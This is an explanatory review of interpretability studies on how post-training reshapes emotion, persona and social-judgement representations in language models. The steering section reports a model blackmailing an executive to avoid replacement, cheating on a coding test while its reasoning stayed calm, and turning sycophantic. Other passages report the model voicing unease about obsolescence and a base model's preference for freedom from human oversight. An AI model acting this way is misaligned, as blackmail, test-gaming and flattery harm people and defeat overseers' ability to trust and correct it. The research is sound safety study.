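Anthropic's researchers chose 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" and "worthless". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, including a delayed flight and an eviction notice. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and bodily sensations.

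The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story from its 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. If μ_e is the average for emotion e, its vector is

$$v_e=\mu_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{j=1}^{171}\mu_j$$

The vector for sadness captures how sad stories differ from emotional stories in general. The researchers removed the directions along which activations varied most in unemotional dialogues.

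The main readings come from about two-thirds of the way through the layers, at the colon in "Assistant:", the last token before the reply. Readings there mostly reflect the tone of the coming reply. Across eight test prompts, they correlated at 0.87 with the average reading over the start of the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. They depend on meaning as well as wording. When a user reported taking Tylenol, the reading for "terrified" was much higher for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, although the two prompts differed by only one digit.

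### What happens when researchers push on an emotion

Steering with these vectors changed the model's behavior. In one test, the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. In another, it had to write a function that summed a list of numbers faster than any legitimate solution could, though a shortcut would pass the tests. The table gives the rates of blackmail and cheating when the researchers added or subtracted a vector 5% as long as a typical activation.

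| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an earlier snapshot of the model, because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so neither steering in itself nor an unpleasant emotion is enough to cause it. Strong steering towards "angry" made the model expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

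Steering the model towards "desperate" could make it cheat while its written reasoning stayed composed, so someone reading only the text could miss the change. Steering it away from "calm" visibly changed the text, producing outbursts in capital letters.

Steering towards pleasant emotions also had drawbacks. Pushing the model towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, though steering away from them made it harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the model normally suggested coincidence and a way to test the idea, but when steered towards "loving" it called the paintings a profound gift.

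### The same probes before and after post-training

To see what post-training had changed, the researchers gave the base model and the finished model neutral questions and emotionally challenging prompts. They measured the cosine similarity between each vector and the activation at the colon, using the same vectors for both models. The table shows some of the 171 averages from their appendix.

| Emotion | Base model | Post-trained model | Change |
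|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 | +0.040 |
| Gloomy | 0.002 | 0.033 | +0.031 |
| Reflective | −0.004 | 0.026 | +0.030 |
| Vulnerable | 0.009 | 0.038 | +0.029 |
| Serene | 0.019 | 0.041 | +0.022 |
| Thankful | 0.020 | 0.039 | +0.019 |
| Calm | 0.007 | 0.011 | +0.004 |
| Desperate | −0.007 | −0.013 | −0.006 |
| Happy | 0.011 | −0.006 | −0.018 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.006 | −0.021 | −0.027 |
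| Exuberant | 0.009 | −0.019 | −0.028 |
| Playful | −0.002 | −0.030 | −0.028 |
| Spiteful | −0.006 | −0.036 | −0.030 |

Adding a vector 0.05 times as long as an activation raises the activation's cosine with that vector by only about 0.05. The shift in "brooding" is therefore nearly as large as the shifts caused by the added vectors that changed the blackmail rate, although those vectors were added throughout the scenario and this shift was measured at one token.

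The researchers describe the overall shift as towards lower valence (less pleasant emotions) and lower arousal (less intense ones). The full list fits lower arousal better than lower valence, since the pleasant emotions "serene", "thankful", "peaceful" and "fulfilled" all rose, while the unpleasant "spiteful", "vindictive" and "vengeful" fell. Post-training seems to have made the assistant quieter and more inward to a greater extent than it made it sad.

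One of the challenging prompts told the model that it was basically perfect. The base model said it was flattered, then mentioned its limitations. The post-trained model said that the praise was inaccurate and made it "a bit uncomfortable". Its readings were lower than the base model's for "jubilant" and "ecstatic" and higher for "brooding" and "sullen". Another prompt asked how the model felt about Anthropic possibly withdrawing it from service. The base model said it would accept the decision. The post-trained model said that, if it had anything like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". Its reading for "brooding" was much higher than the base model's, and its readings for "self-confident" and "cheerful" were lower.

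The base model's answer about being withdrawn already described the model as an AI assistant created by Anthropic. As with refusals, the base model could apparently already produce an assistant character, so the comparison shows how post-training changed that character, not how it first appeared.

### Uneven across emotions, uniform across situations

Across the 171 emotions, the base and post-trained readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. The changes from base to post-trained readings correlated at 0.90 between the two kinds of prompts, so the emotions that rose on neutral prompts mostly rose on challenging ones too.

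A single change can produce both patterns. Suppose post-training adds the same vector d to the activation at the colon, whatever the prompt:

$$h_{\text{post}}(x)\approx h_{\text{base}}(x)+d$$

If v̂_e is the vector for emotion e scaled to length 1, its reading then changes by

$$\hat v_e\cdot h_{\text{post}}(x)-\hat v_e\cdot h_{\text{base}}(x)\approx\hat v_e\cdot d$$

The prompt x has dropped out, so the change is the same in every situation. But it differs between emotions, because it depends on the angle between each emotion's vector and d. "Brooding" would point partly along d, "playful" partly against it, and "desperate" almost at right angles to it. The 171 changes may therefore come from only one or a few underlying changes. (The published readings are cosines, which also depend on the activation's length, but this makes little difference if post-training leaves the length about the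 same.)

The lower correlation on challenging prompts doesn't contradict this. If the shifts are unrelated to the base readings, the correlation between base and post-trained readings should be

$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(s_d/s_b)^2}}$$

where s_d is the spread of the shifts across emotions and s_b the spread of the base readings. A correlation of 0.83 implies that s_d is about 0.67 times s_b, and a correlation of 0.67 implies about 1.1 times. The same pattern of shifts, only stronger, would therefore lower the correlation on challenging prompts, and the researchers did find somewhat larger shifts there.

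Training would plausibly change tone in general, since developers want measured replies to almost every prompt. But a constant shift at the colon could also come from learning the chat format, and emotion probes would pick up any part of that shift that lay along their vectors. Control directions unrelated to emotion, like those Tsatsos used for harmfulness, would help separate the two explanations. The tone of the replies changed in the same direction as the probe readings, which supports the emotional explanation. The shifts also grew from the early to the middle and late layers, where the model prepares its reply.

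Post-training hardly changed the average readings for "desperate" and "calm", two concepts that had large effects on blackmail and cheating. The prompts contained no blackmail scenarios or impossible coding tasks, so post-training may have changed the readings more in those situations. The averages alone provide no evidence that it made the assistant less prone to desperation.

Post-training also changed the model's choices without changing the related emotion readings much. The researchers asked both models to choose between pairs of 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo ratings, as in chess. In the base model, being free from human oversight scored 1619, slightly above translating text at 1556. In the post-trained model, being free from oversight fell to 620, while translating text rose slightly to 1588. But when the models processed text about being free from oversight, the "hostile"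 reading was almost the same in both (0.012 and 0.011), and "blissful" fell only from 0.006 to zero. The two sets of ratings used slightly different scoring, but that can't explain such a large change in rank. Post-training must have changed this preference mainly through something these two readings don't capture.

### Do the vectors keep their meaning?

The researchers extracted the vectors only from the post-trained model, so the comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing in the base model. They cite the Sonnet 4.5 system card, which reports that representations were stable across post-training. They also steered the base model with these vectors, and its preferences shifted much as the post-trained model's did. But as with the honesty direction, successful steering doesn't rule out a moderate rotation of the concepts' directions during post-training.

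Rotation would also weaken the vectors' readings in the base model, and there is a possible hint of this in the published numbers. The average size of the readings, ignoring signs, is 0.010 in the base model and 0.016 in the post-trained one. For rotation alone to explain that gap, the directions would have to turn by about 51 degrees, much further than Tsatsos found for harmfulness. Weaker readings also can't explain why "brooding" went from negative to positive and "obstinate" from positive to negative. Rotation may have exaggerated some shifts, but it probably didn't produce the whole pattern.

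Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied the same method to the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories by Sonnet 4.5, and found a similar arrangement of vectors. The main axis of variation correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of valence, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The second axis correlated at 0.67 with arousal, compared with 0.66 in Claude, but only in later layers and when all 171 emotions were included. A model can therefore organise emotions in this way without assistant training.

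The arrangement would stay the same if training rotated all the vectors together, so Hollowell goes too far in presenting this as the evidence about directions that Anthropic's comparison lacked. In Claude, for example, Anthropic's researchers found that vectors for the current speaker's emotions and for the other speaker's emotions were arranged in nearly the same way, yet the two vectors for any one emotion were almost at right angles. Hollowell proposes a direct test for Gemma, which would extract emotion vectors from the base and instruct versions of the same model and measure the angles between them.

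The choice of stories also affects the vectors. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) made emotion vectors in two open assistants, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using stories written by each model (*Where Do Models Find Happiness?*). The vectors' main axis tracked valence (how pleasant an emotion is) whichever model wrote the stories, with peak correlations of 0.72 to 0.83. For arousal (how intense an emotion is), the highest correlation was 0.21 with Apertus's stories and 0.45 with Gemma's. Arousal is thus harder to measure consistently than valence, which matters for any claim that post-training lowers arousal.

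### Instruction tuning in smaller models

The effect of post-training on emotion concepts may also depend on the model family. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) made vectors for 20 emotions in base and instruct versions of three open models. Jeong took activations both while the models wrote their own stories and while they read pre-written passages. Each model was scored by the average cosine similarity between its vectors for different emotions, so a lower score means that the model separates the emotions better.

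| Model | Writing, base | Writing, instruct | Change | Reading, base | Reading, instruct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.633 | 0.441 | −0.192 | 0.668 | 0.596 | −0.072 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.531 | 0.493 | −0.038 | 0.630 | 0.606 | −0.024 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.439 | 0.442 | +0.003 | 0.597 | 0.601 | +0.004 |

Jeong concludes that instruction tuning can strengthen emotion representations during writing but barely affects them during reading. This difference may arise simply because base models often fail to follow a request for a sad story, so their stories may contain less of the intended emotion. The reading test avoids this problem, and the smaller Llama still improved by 0.072 on it, which seems too large to count as no change.

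The score also reflects what all the emotion vectors share, as well as how they differ. Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text, so each vector still contains whatever distinguishes emotional stories in general from neutral ones. Anthropic's method subtracts the average over all emotions, so its vectors add up to zero before the clean-up step. If n such vectors have equal length, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(n−1), or about −0.05 for 20 emotions. The choice of baseline may therefore partly explain Jeong's much higher scores and the failure to find opposite directions for happiness and sadness. The clear valence axis in Apertus-8B also suggests that small models organise emotions better than Jeong's scores imply.

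The evidence for a difference between families is thin. It rests on three pairs of models, with ten stories or three passages per emotion. Jeong ran significance tests on only one model, and those compared writing with reading, not base with instruct. The 8-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral are also missing from the paper's list of models. However, some behavioural evidence also suggests that families differ. Hollowell cites Soligo and colleagues' finding that the base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo were about equally prone to expressing distress, but instruction tuning increased this tendency in Gemma.

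### What the readings can't show about feeling

A higher reading for "sad" means the model's activation has moved towards the pattern it shows on sad stories, but it doesn't show that the model feels sad. The same vectors respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, so if a high reading meant feeling, the model would feel the grief of everyone it read about. The readings also depend on the passage the model is processing. Anthropic's researchers looked for a probe that would track a speaker's emotion at every token, even where the emotion wasn't relevant, and found none that worked convincingly on ordinary text. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

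They do say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning these representations affect its behaviour much as emotions affect a person's. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, consider even this too strong. They argue that the brain activity in a human emotion varies greatly from one occasion to the next, so a consistent vector for fear looks more like knowledge of the word's meaning than like fear. But averaging over 1,200 stories produces one vector per emotion however much the individual cases vary, so the existence of a vector is poor evidence either way about whether there is a distinct emotional state.

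Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Claude's emotion vectors only influence what it writes, like any other feature of the context, whereas fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for some time. The steering experiments showed large effects on choices and plans, but they measured only behaviour. They didn't test, for example, whether steering the model towards "afraid" makes its attention concentrate on threats. Researchers could test this, and a positive result would strengthen the case for functional emotions, though it still wouldn't show that the model feels anything.

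### The Assistant Axis

A change in emotional tone may be part of a broader change in which character the model plays. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that separates the assistant from other characters in the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, with five different instructions for each character. They also collected answers from the model as itself. The axis is then

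$$a=\mu_{\text{assistant}}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mu_k$$

where each μ is an average activation over answers and N is the number of characters that the model played convincingly.

This contrast is close to the main way the characters differ from one another. Lu and colleagues computed the direction of greatest variation among the characters alone. The assistant fell almost at one end, near evaluators and consultants, while bards and ghosts fell towards the other. The order of the characters was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

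Most of this structure seems to come from pretraining. Lu and colleagues ran the answers of Gemma 2 27B's instruct version through its base version, and the main directions of variation in the two models' internal representations were nearly identical. This shows that the base model distinguishes these characters when it processes their answers, but not that it would play the assistant when generating text. To test generation, they steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the instruct models' axes while the base models completed phrases such as "My job is to". With steering, the completions described more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a spiritual purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant comes mainly from helpful human characters, and that post-training added other associations, such as being an AI.

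In a parallel analysis of personality traits, the main direction had "calm" and "methodical" at the assistant's end and "flippant" and "bitter" at the other. This resembles the fall in "playful" and "spiteful" in Claude, but the resemblance is only suggestive because the two studies used different models and did not compare their directions within one model.

Post-training doesn't hold the model firmly at the assistant's end. Conversations about coding kept the models there, while emotional disclosures and questions about the models' own nature moved them away. Qwen gave harmful answers more often after a first turn that moved it further from the assistant, with a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5. Distance wasn't the only factor, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel at about the same distance from the assistant.

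To test whether position on the axis matters causally, Lu and colleagues set a minimum τ for the activation's component along it:

$$h\leftarrow h-\hat a\,\min(h\cdot\hat a-\tau,\,0)$$

where â is the axis scaled to length 1. Activations already above the minimum stay as they are, and those below it move up to τ. The prompts in this test told the model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. The cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. It had to act on 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. None of the models was a frontier system or used reasoning training, so assistants with more extensive post-training may hold their character better.

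## What does training do to trust, fairness and other social judgements?

An assistant's answers often depend on judgements about people, such as whether a product review sounds sincere or how much a user already knows. Researchers have found representations of several social judgements inside language models, but few studies compare a model before and after alignment training. The best comparisons concern race, gender and disability. For trust, warmth and competence, the evidence comes from models at a single stage of training, or from fine-tuning that was not alignment training. All the activation measurements come from open models, most with 1 to 9 billion parameters and none with more than 72 billion.

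### Warmth, competence and appraisals

Social psychologists use two dimensions, warmth and competence, to describe much of how people judge one another. Warmth is how well-meaning someone seems, and competence is how able they seem to act on their intentions. Later work split warmth into trust, which concerns honesty and fairness, and sociability, which concerns friendliness. These judgements can differ for the same person. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026) gives the example of a post that accuses a politician of lying and hiding emails. The post expresses strong distrust but portrays the politician as moderately competent.

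Appraisals are judgements about a situation, such as whether it was fair, how certain it was and who was responsible. Psychologists use them to explain why the same event produces different emotions. A customer whose new kettle breaks may feel angry if the shop seems responsible, or regretful if they dropped it themselves.

People often disagree about such judgements, which limits how accurately a probe can predict them. Ayesh and colleagues had four to seven people rate each of 1,633 examples, which paired a sentence with a person or group it mentions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.60 for trust, 0.50 for sociability and 0.30 for competence. If a probe predicts competence poorly, the cause may therefore be inconsistent labels more than a weak representation.

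### Trustworthiness before and after fine-tuning

*Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) comes closest to measuring how training affects trust. The researchers used 1,400 first-person accounts of buying and using products. Readers had rated how trustworthy each account seemed, and the writers had reported their own appraisals, emotions and intentions. The researchers turned each five-point rating into a yes-or-no label, counting 3 and above as yes.

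They ran the accounts through the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. They trained a probe for each head on 80% of the accounts and tested it on the rest. Then they fine-tuned the models on the trust labels with LoRA and repeated the measurements. The table gives the accuracy of the best probe before fine-tuning. It also gives the accuracy, before and after fine-tuning, of what appear to be the models' own high-or-low answers.

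| Model | Best probe, before | Model's answers, before | Model's answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.5% | 56.8% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.8% | 56.1% | 63.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.9% | 64.8% | 66.2% |

Yeo and colleagues conclude that models learn trust cues during pretraining, and that fine-tuning refines these signals without reorganising them. The experiment can't support the claim about pretraining, because the models that the paper calls "base" had already been trained as assistants. Their trust signal could have come from pretraining, post-training or both. The experiment also didn't test alignment training, because the fine-tuning taught the models to rate reviews, the same judgement that the probes were meant to detect.

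Trust was readable in much the same layers and heads before and after fine-tuning, which is evidence against reorganisation. But the researchers didn't compare directions or test a probe from one version on the other, so their results show only that the signal stayed in roughly the same place.

The probe scores are also less impressive than they look. Each is the best of roughly 800 to 1,000 heads, tested on about 280 accounts. If the two classes are equally common, a useless probe has an expected accuracy of 50% and a standard error of

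$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{280}}\approx 3.0\%$$

The best of 1,000 independent useless probes would then score about 60% by luck, nearly as high as Qwen's 61.8%. Attention heads aren't independent, so the best score by luck would probably be somewhat lower. Probes on the residual stream also did best in the middle-to-late layers of all three models, which suggests a weak signal exists.

The prompt told the model that it was an evaluator of trustworthiness and asked for a one-word answer, "high" or "low". At the last token, a probe could therefore be reading the answer that the model was about to give, rather than a spontaneous judgement of trust.

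Another interpretation of the table is that fine-tuning mainly taught the models to use information they already had, which would be a change of readout. This would explain why each model's answers after fine-tuning were about as accurate as the best probe had been before it. However, the differences are small for a test of this size, and Mistral's gain could easily be chance.

Yeo and colleagues also trained probes for the writers' appraisals and emotions. Fairness, certainty, the writer's own responsibility and joy gave some of the highest scores, while difficulty and disgust gave low ones. The researchers connect this ranking to the appraisals that matter most for trust. But they scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of positive cases that a probe finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. If a proportion p of the accounts are positive, a probe that always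 answers "yes" scores

$$F_1=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A classifier that labels every account positive gets an F1 score of 0.89 when 80% of accounts are positive and 0.18 when 10% are. Fairness could therefore outscore disgust only because more writers reported it. A high score also doesn't show that a model connects fairness with trust, since two concepts can be readable from the same activations along unrelated directions.

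### Warmth, competence and trust at a single stage

Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, give much stronger evidence that assistants represent warmth and competence. They asked three instruct models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, to write messages from users with particular traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". Combining 131 warmth traits with 104 competence traits gave about 275,000 messages per model. Probes predicted the intended traits from each model's activations, with peak F1 scores of 75 to 90 for warmth and 75 to 85 for competence. In most layers, the probes did better than classifiers that used only word counts.

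The models' written answers were much less informative. When asked for an impression of the current user based on that user's message, the models gave answers that matched the intended trait only 48 to 57% of the time, because they nearly always described the user as warm and competent. Post-training might have caused this flattery, but the evidence is mixed. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B described users as warm in 48% of cases, compared with 96% for the instruct version, but it described them as competent even more often than the instruct version did. The other two base models already described users as warm very often. Deas and McKeown didn't run their probes on base models, so this comparison covers only the models' answers, which were collected in slightly different formats.

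The impressions also varied with dialect. The probes gave the same content lower scores for competence, and slightly lower scores for warmth, when it was in African American Language rather than the English typical of white Americans. In real conversations, low competence scores predicted more hedging in the reply. It would therefore be useful to know whether alignment training weakens or strengthens these associations.

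In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a similar gap between internal readings and behaviour. They extracted an expertise direction by contrasting statements from experts and novices. In three instruct models, stating a user's race, gender or income could shift the reading along this direction, but the complexity of the answers hardly changed with race or gender. The shifts did not always follow stereotypes, since Gemma-2-9B had high expertise readings for low-income, Black and Hispanic users. Steering along the direction changed hiring decisions, raising the share of applicants that Gemma-2-2B accepted from 50% to 75% or lowering it to 25%. In Llama-3-8B, though, rejected applicants often had higher expertise readings than accepted ones. The results suggest that an assistant can carry associations it rarely expresses, but because the study didn't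 include base models, it can't show that post-training suppressed their expression.

Trust between two people is a different concept from the trustworthiness of a text. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2026) studied trust between people in GPT-J-6B, an older base model. The researchers used one-line stories about two colleagues to extract vectors for trust and for the concepts that five human theories connect with it. They then averaged the cosine similarities between the trust vector and the vectors for each theory's concepts. Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, which treats trust as a set of beliefs about another person's competence, willingness and predictability, had the highest average, at 0.73. Marsh's theory was second at 0.70, and Mayer's was last at 0.45.

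This ranking depends heavily on two concepts, benevolence and willingness to take a risk for the other person. Their cosines with trust were −0.14 and −0.85, although Mayer's theory connects both with trust and McKnight's includes benevolence. Removing benevolence would raise McKnight's theory from 0.66 to 0.83 and put it first, while removing both concepts would raise Mayer's to 0.72. It is therefore hard to say which theory fits the model best. The study also has no later version of GPT-J-6B, so it can't measure a change.

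### Legal principles in base models and assistants

One experiment on constitutional law compared base models with their post-trained versions. A researcher had Claude Opus 4.5 score 49 landmark US Supreme Court opinions on how much they relied on free expression, equal protection, due process, federalism, and privacy or liberty. The researcher then gave open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters the facts of each case and a question about how the court should rule, and tried to predict the five scores from the activation at the last token using a regression.

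In most of the post-trained models, the regression predicted the real scores better than 99% or more of the regressions on shuffled scores predicted theirs. In the base models, it didn't consistently beat the shuffled regressions. Qwen2.5-32B was the exception. Its base version scored higher than its post-trained version, whose result was indistinguishable from noise.

This suggests that the concept appears only after post-training, but there is a simpler explanation, because the measurement was taken at the last token of the prompt. An assistant has to give a ruling next, so information about the relevant principles should be available at that token. A base model may represent the same information at the tokens that describe the case, but not at the last one. Probing those earlier tokens would help to distinguish the two explanations.

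Interventions gave mixed results. Copying activations from the post-trained Gemma-2-27B into its base version led the base version to name the relevant principles, but in most other model families, the patched models' text remained largely incoherent. Steering the post-trained Gemma towards a principle made that principle appear in 11 of 25 cases where it had been absent. Steering away from a principle removed it in 5 cases but made it more prominent in 7, so the steering directions don't control the rulings in any simple way.

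### Race and the meaning of "black"

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruct versions of Llama 3 on racial stereotypes, using 9,232 prompts. Explicit prompts asked, for example, whether the model agreed that "black" was more related to a revolver and "white" to a wallet. Implicit prompts asked it to assign the words "black" and "white" to the two objects. Other prompts used negative adjectives or words for guilt.

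In the 70-billion-parameter model, alignment reduced biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. On implicit prompts, however, it raised the share of answers that paired "black" with the negative word from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random pairing would give 50%. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", the aligned model's rate was 38.5%. With an instruction to treat "black" and "white" purely as colours, the rate was 93.6%, about the same as without it.

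These results suggest that the aligned model was treating the words as colours. Sun and colleagues tested this in the 8-billion-parameter versions by copying the activation for "black" or "white" into a new prompt, which asked whether a word referred to race or colour. Their race-blind score is

$$r_{\text{blind}}=\Delta P_{\text{colour}}-\Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

where each term is the change in the probability of that answer, averaged over the layers from which the activation came. A positive score means that the activation favours colour. The table gives the scores for implicit prompts.

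| Words in the prompt | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white", purely as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names associated with race | −0.038 | −0.345 |

Post-training seems to have made the model distinguish more sharply between the racial and colour meanings of a word, and read the word as a colour when the context is ambiguous. Sun and colleagues conclude that alignment makes the model blind to race in such contexts, so its safeguards against racial bias aren't triggered. But the aligned model represented race more strongly than the base model when the prompt contained names, so "blindness" is a poor description of the overall change.

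The base model's scores are hard to interpret because they were nearly the same for names and for explicit colours, where the correct answers differ. The test may not work well in a model that is poor at answering multiple-choice questions. A second method had the models describe their own activations in words. On implicit prompts, the aligned model gave 74% fewer descriptions related to race than the base model, which is better evidence that the base model's activations contained racial meaning. But it also gave 60% fewer on explicit prompts, where alignment had reduced bias in the larger model, so less racial content in the activations doesn't always go with more bias.

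Two interventions provide some causal support. The researchers took activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them as the model processed the implicit prompts. This lowered the 8-billion-parameter assistant's rate of biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%, and it worked best in early layers. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that interpreted the words racially reduced the rate to about 42%. Inserting activations is the better causal test, because the fine-tuning examples also taught the model to discuss racial disparities.

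The explanation about safeguards is less certain, because the smaller assistant still gave biased answers to 61.1% of explicit prompts. Its safeguards evidently weren't working well even when race was the obvious subject. Part of the increase on the implicit test may also come from stronger associations with the colour black, rather than with race. Many English expressions link the colour with guilt and misfortune, and Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial.

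### Gender, race and disability in hiring

Demographic labels can also influence a decision more after training, even if the model represents them the same way. Wang, Shen and Thaler tested ten matched pairs of base and instruct models in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026). Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates for jobs in 177 occupations. The résumés stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status, and the researchers estimated how much each attribute changed the log odds of selection.

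They report that alignment raised the advantage of female candidates by 396% and of Black candidates by 413%, and increased the penalty for disability by 152%. But the base models chose almost at random, and the weight on every qualification also rose, by 235 to 352%. To allow for this, we can divide each demographic effect by the effect of one more year of work experience.

| | Log odds, base | Log odds, instruct | Years of experience, base | Years of experience, instruct |
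|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.026 | 0.126 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −0.37 | −0.22 |
| One more year of experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 1 | 1 |

By this measure, the advantages grew only slightly and the disability penalty shrank. Most of the amplification seems to come from post-training making the models respond more strongly to everything in the résumé. The larger effects still matter to applicants because they change who gets selected.

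The researchers then looked inside Olmo-3-32B. They changed one demographic label of the first candidate and measured how far this moved the activation at the last token towards choosing that candidate:

$$\text{CE}_l=\left(h_l(x')-h_l(x)\right)\cdot\left(u_1-u_2\right)$$

Here x and x′ are the prompts before and after the change, h_l is the activation at layer l, and u₁ and u₂ are the output vectors for the answers "1" and "2". Post-training hardly changed this effect in the early layers. At the final layer, the effect rose by 0.440 for Black candidates and 0.267 for female candidates, and fell by 0.083 for disabled candidates. Averaged over all layers, the shift was also least favourable for disabled candidates in Olmo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-72B.

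Wang and colleagues describe this as a change in how models encode disability, but they measured how a label affects the model's decision, so training could have changed only how models use their representation of disability. Even just making the models more decisive could produce the same pattern of advantages and penalties, by enlarging the small ones already present in the base models.

The training data may explain the difference between groups. In the safety part of Olmo 3's SFT data, examples that advocate equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. This is a correlation in one model family, and nobody has tested the explanation by adding such examples and retraining the model.

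### Which social concepts have a real comparison?

The most direct comparison between base models and assistants is for race, because Sun and colleagues examined the activations for the words themselves. For gender and disability, the comparison covers only how they influence a hiring decision. The legal experiment includes equal protection and due process, which are close to fairness, but it has few cases and examines the model only at the end of the prompt. In earlier work, Qian and colleagues probed a model for fairness throughout pretraining, so their results don't show what alignment training does.

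Researchers have compared representations of perceived trustworthiness before and after fine-tuning on trust labels, but not between a base model and an assistant. This research includes no before-and-after comparison specific to sociability, competence or trust between two people. Warmth is a partial exception, since Scherbakov and colleagues extracted it, along with many other concepts, from both base and instruct models. They found close overall agreement in Qwen3-8B, which makes a complete change in warmth unlikely but doesn't isolate that concept. *MENTIS* (2026) reports that preference training shifted value-laden concepts more than factual ones on average, but this average doesn't show how trust or competence changed. Researchers could test for such changes directly by running Deas and McKeown's messages through the base and instruct versions of each model and comparing the directions.

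## When many concepts are measured together, which change most?

We can't tell from separate studies whether training changes refusal more than fairness, because they used different models, examples and measurements. It is better to measure many concepts in the same models with one method. *MENTIS* does this for preference training, and Elcock and colleagues did it for assistants trained further on mathematics and code. Both found that some concepts changed more than others. The evidence on training for mathematics and code is considerably stronger, because two of the four comparisons in *MENTIS* may compare a model with itself. The main evidence in both cases comes from open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

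### Measuring how activations turn between layers

*MENTIS* compares pairs of checkpoints from before and after preference training. The researchers gave both checkpoints in each pair the same prompts from LITMUS, a benchmark that in their version has 20,439 prompts and 18 main concepts, including justice, peace and war. They measured torsion, their term for how much the activations rotate from one layer to the next as the model reads a prompt. They didn't extract a direction for each concept.

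The calculation starts with the activations at all T tokens of a prompt, reduced to 64 dimensions. Subtracting the average over the tokens leaves a matrix C_l for layer l, with one row per token. The researchers then compute the cross-layer covariance

$$M_l=\frac1T\,C_l^{\top}C_{l+1}$$

The entry in row i and column j is large if tokens with a high value on coordinate i at one layer tend to have a high value on coordinate j at the next. Rotation makes this matrix lopsided, because coordinate i then feeds into j with one sign while j feeds into i with the other. The skew-symmetric part of the matrix isolates the lopsidedness, and its overall size is the main torsion measure, T1:

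$$S_l=\frac{M_l-M_l^{\top}}{2},\qquad \mathrm{T1}_l=\|S_l\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(S_l)_{ij}^2}$$

Suppose an activation had two uncorrelated coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and the next layer rotated every activation by 30 degrees. Then

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.87&-0.5\\0.5&0.87\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.5\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{T1}=\sqrt{0.25+0.25}\approx0.71$$

If the next layer doubled every activation without rotating it, M would be symmetric and T1 would be zero. The researchers calculate T1 before and after preference training and average the difference over all prompts for a concept.

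T1 is presented as a measure of rotation alone, but as defined it also depends on the size of the activations and on uneven stretching. A layer that rotated the activations by 30 degrees and doubled them would have a T1 of 1.41, so training could raise T1 just by making activations larger. If the two coordinates had a correlation of 0.5 and the next layer doubled only the first, T1 would be 0.35 without any rotation.

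A large shift in torsion for a concept such as "war" means that training changed how much the activations turn while the model reads prompts about war, but the direction that represents war could have stayed the same. Because the shift is the difference between two amounts of turning, it would be zero if training made the activations turn equally far in a different plane.

### Values, facts and the word "war"

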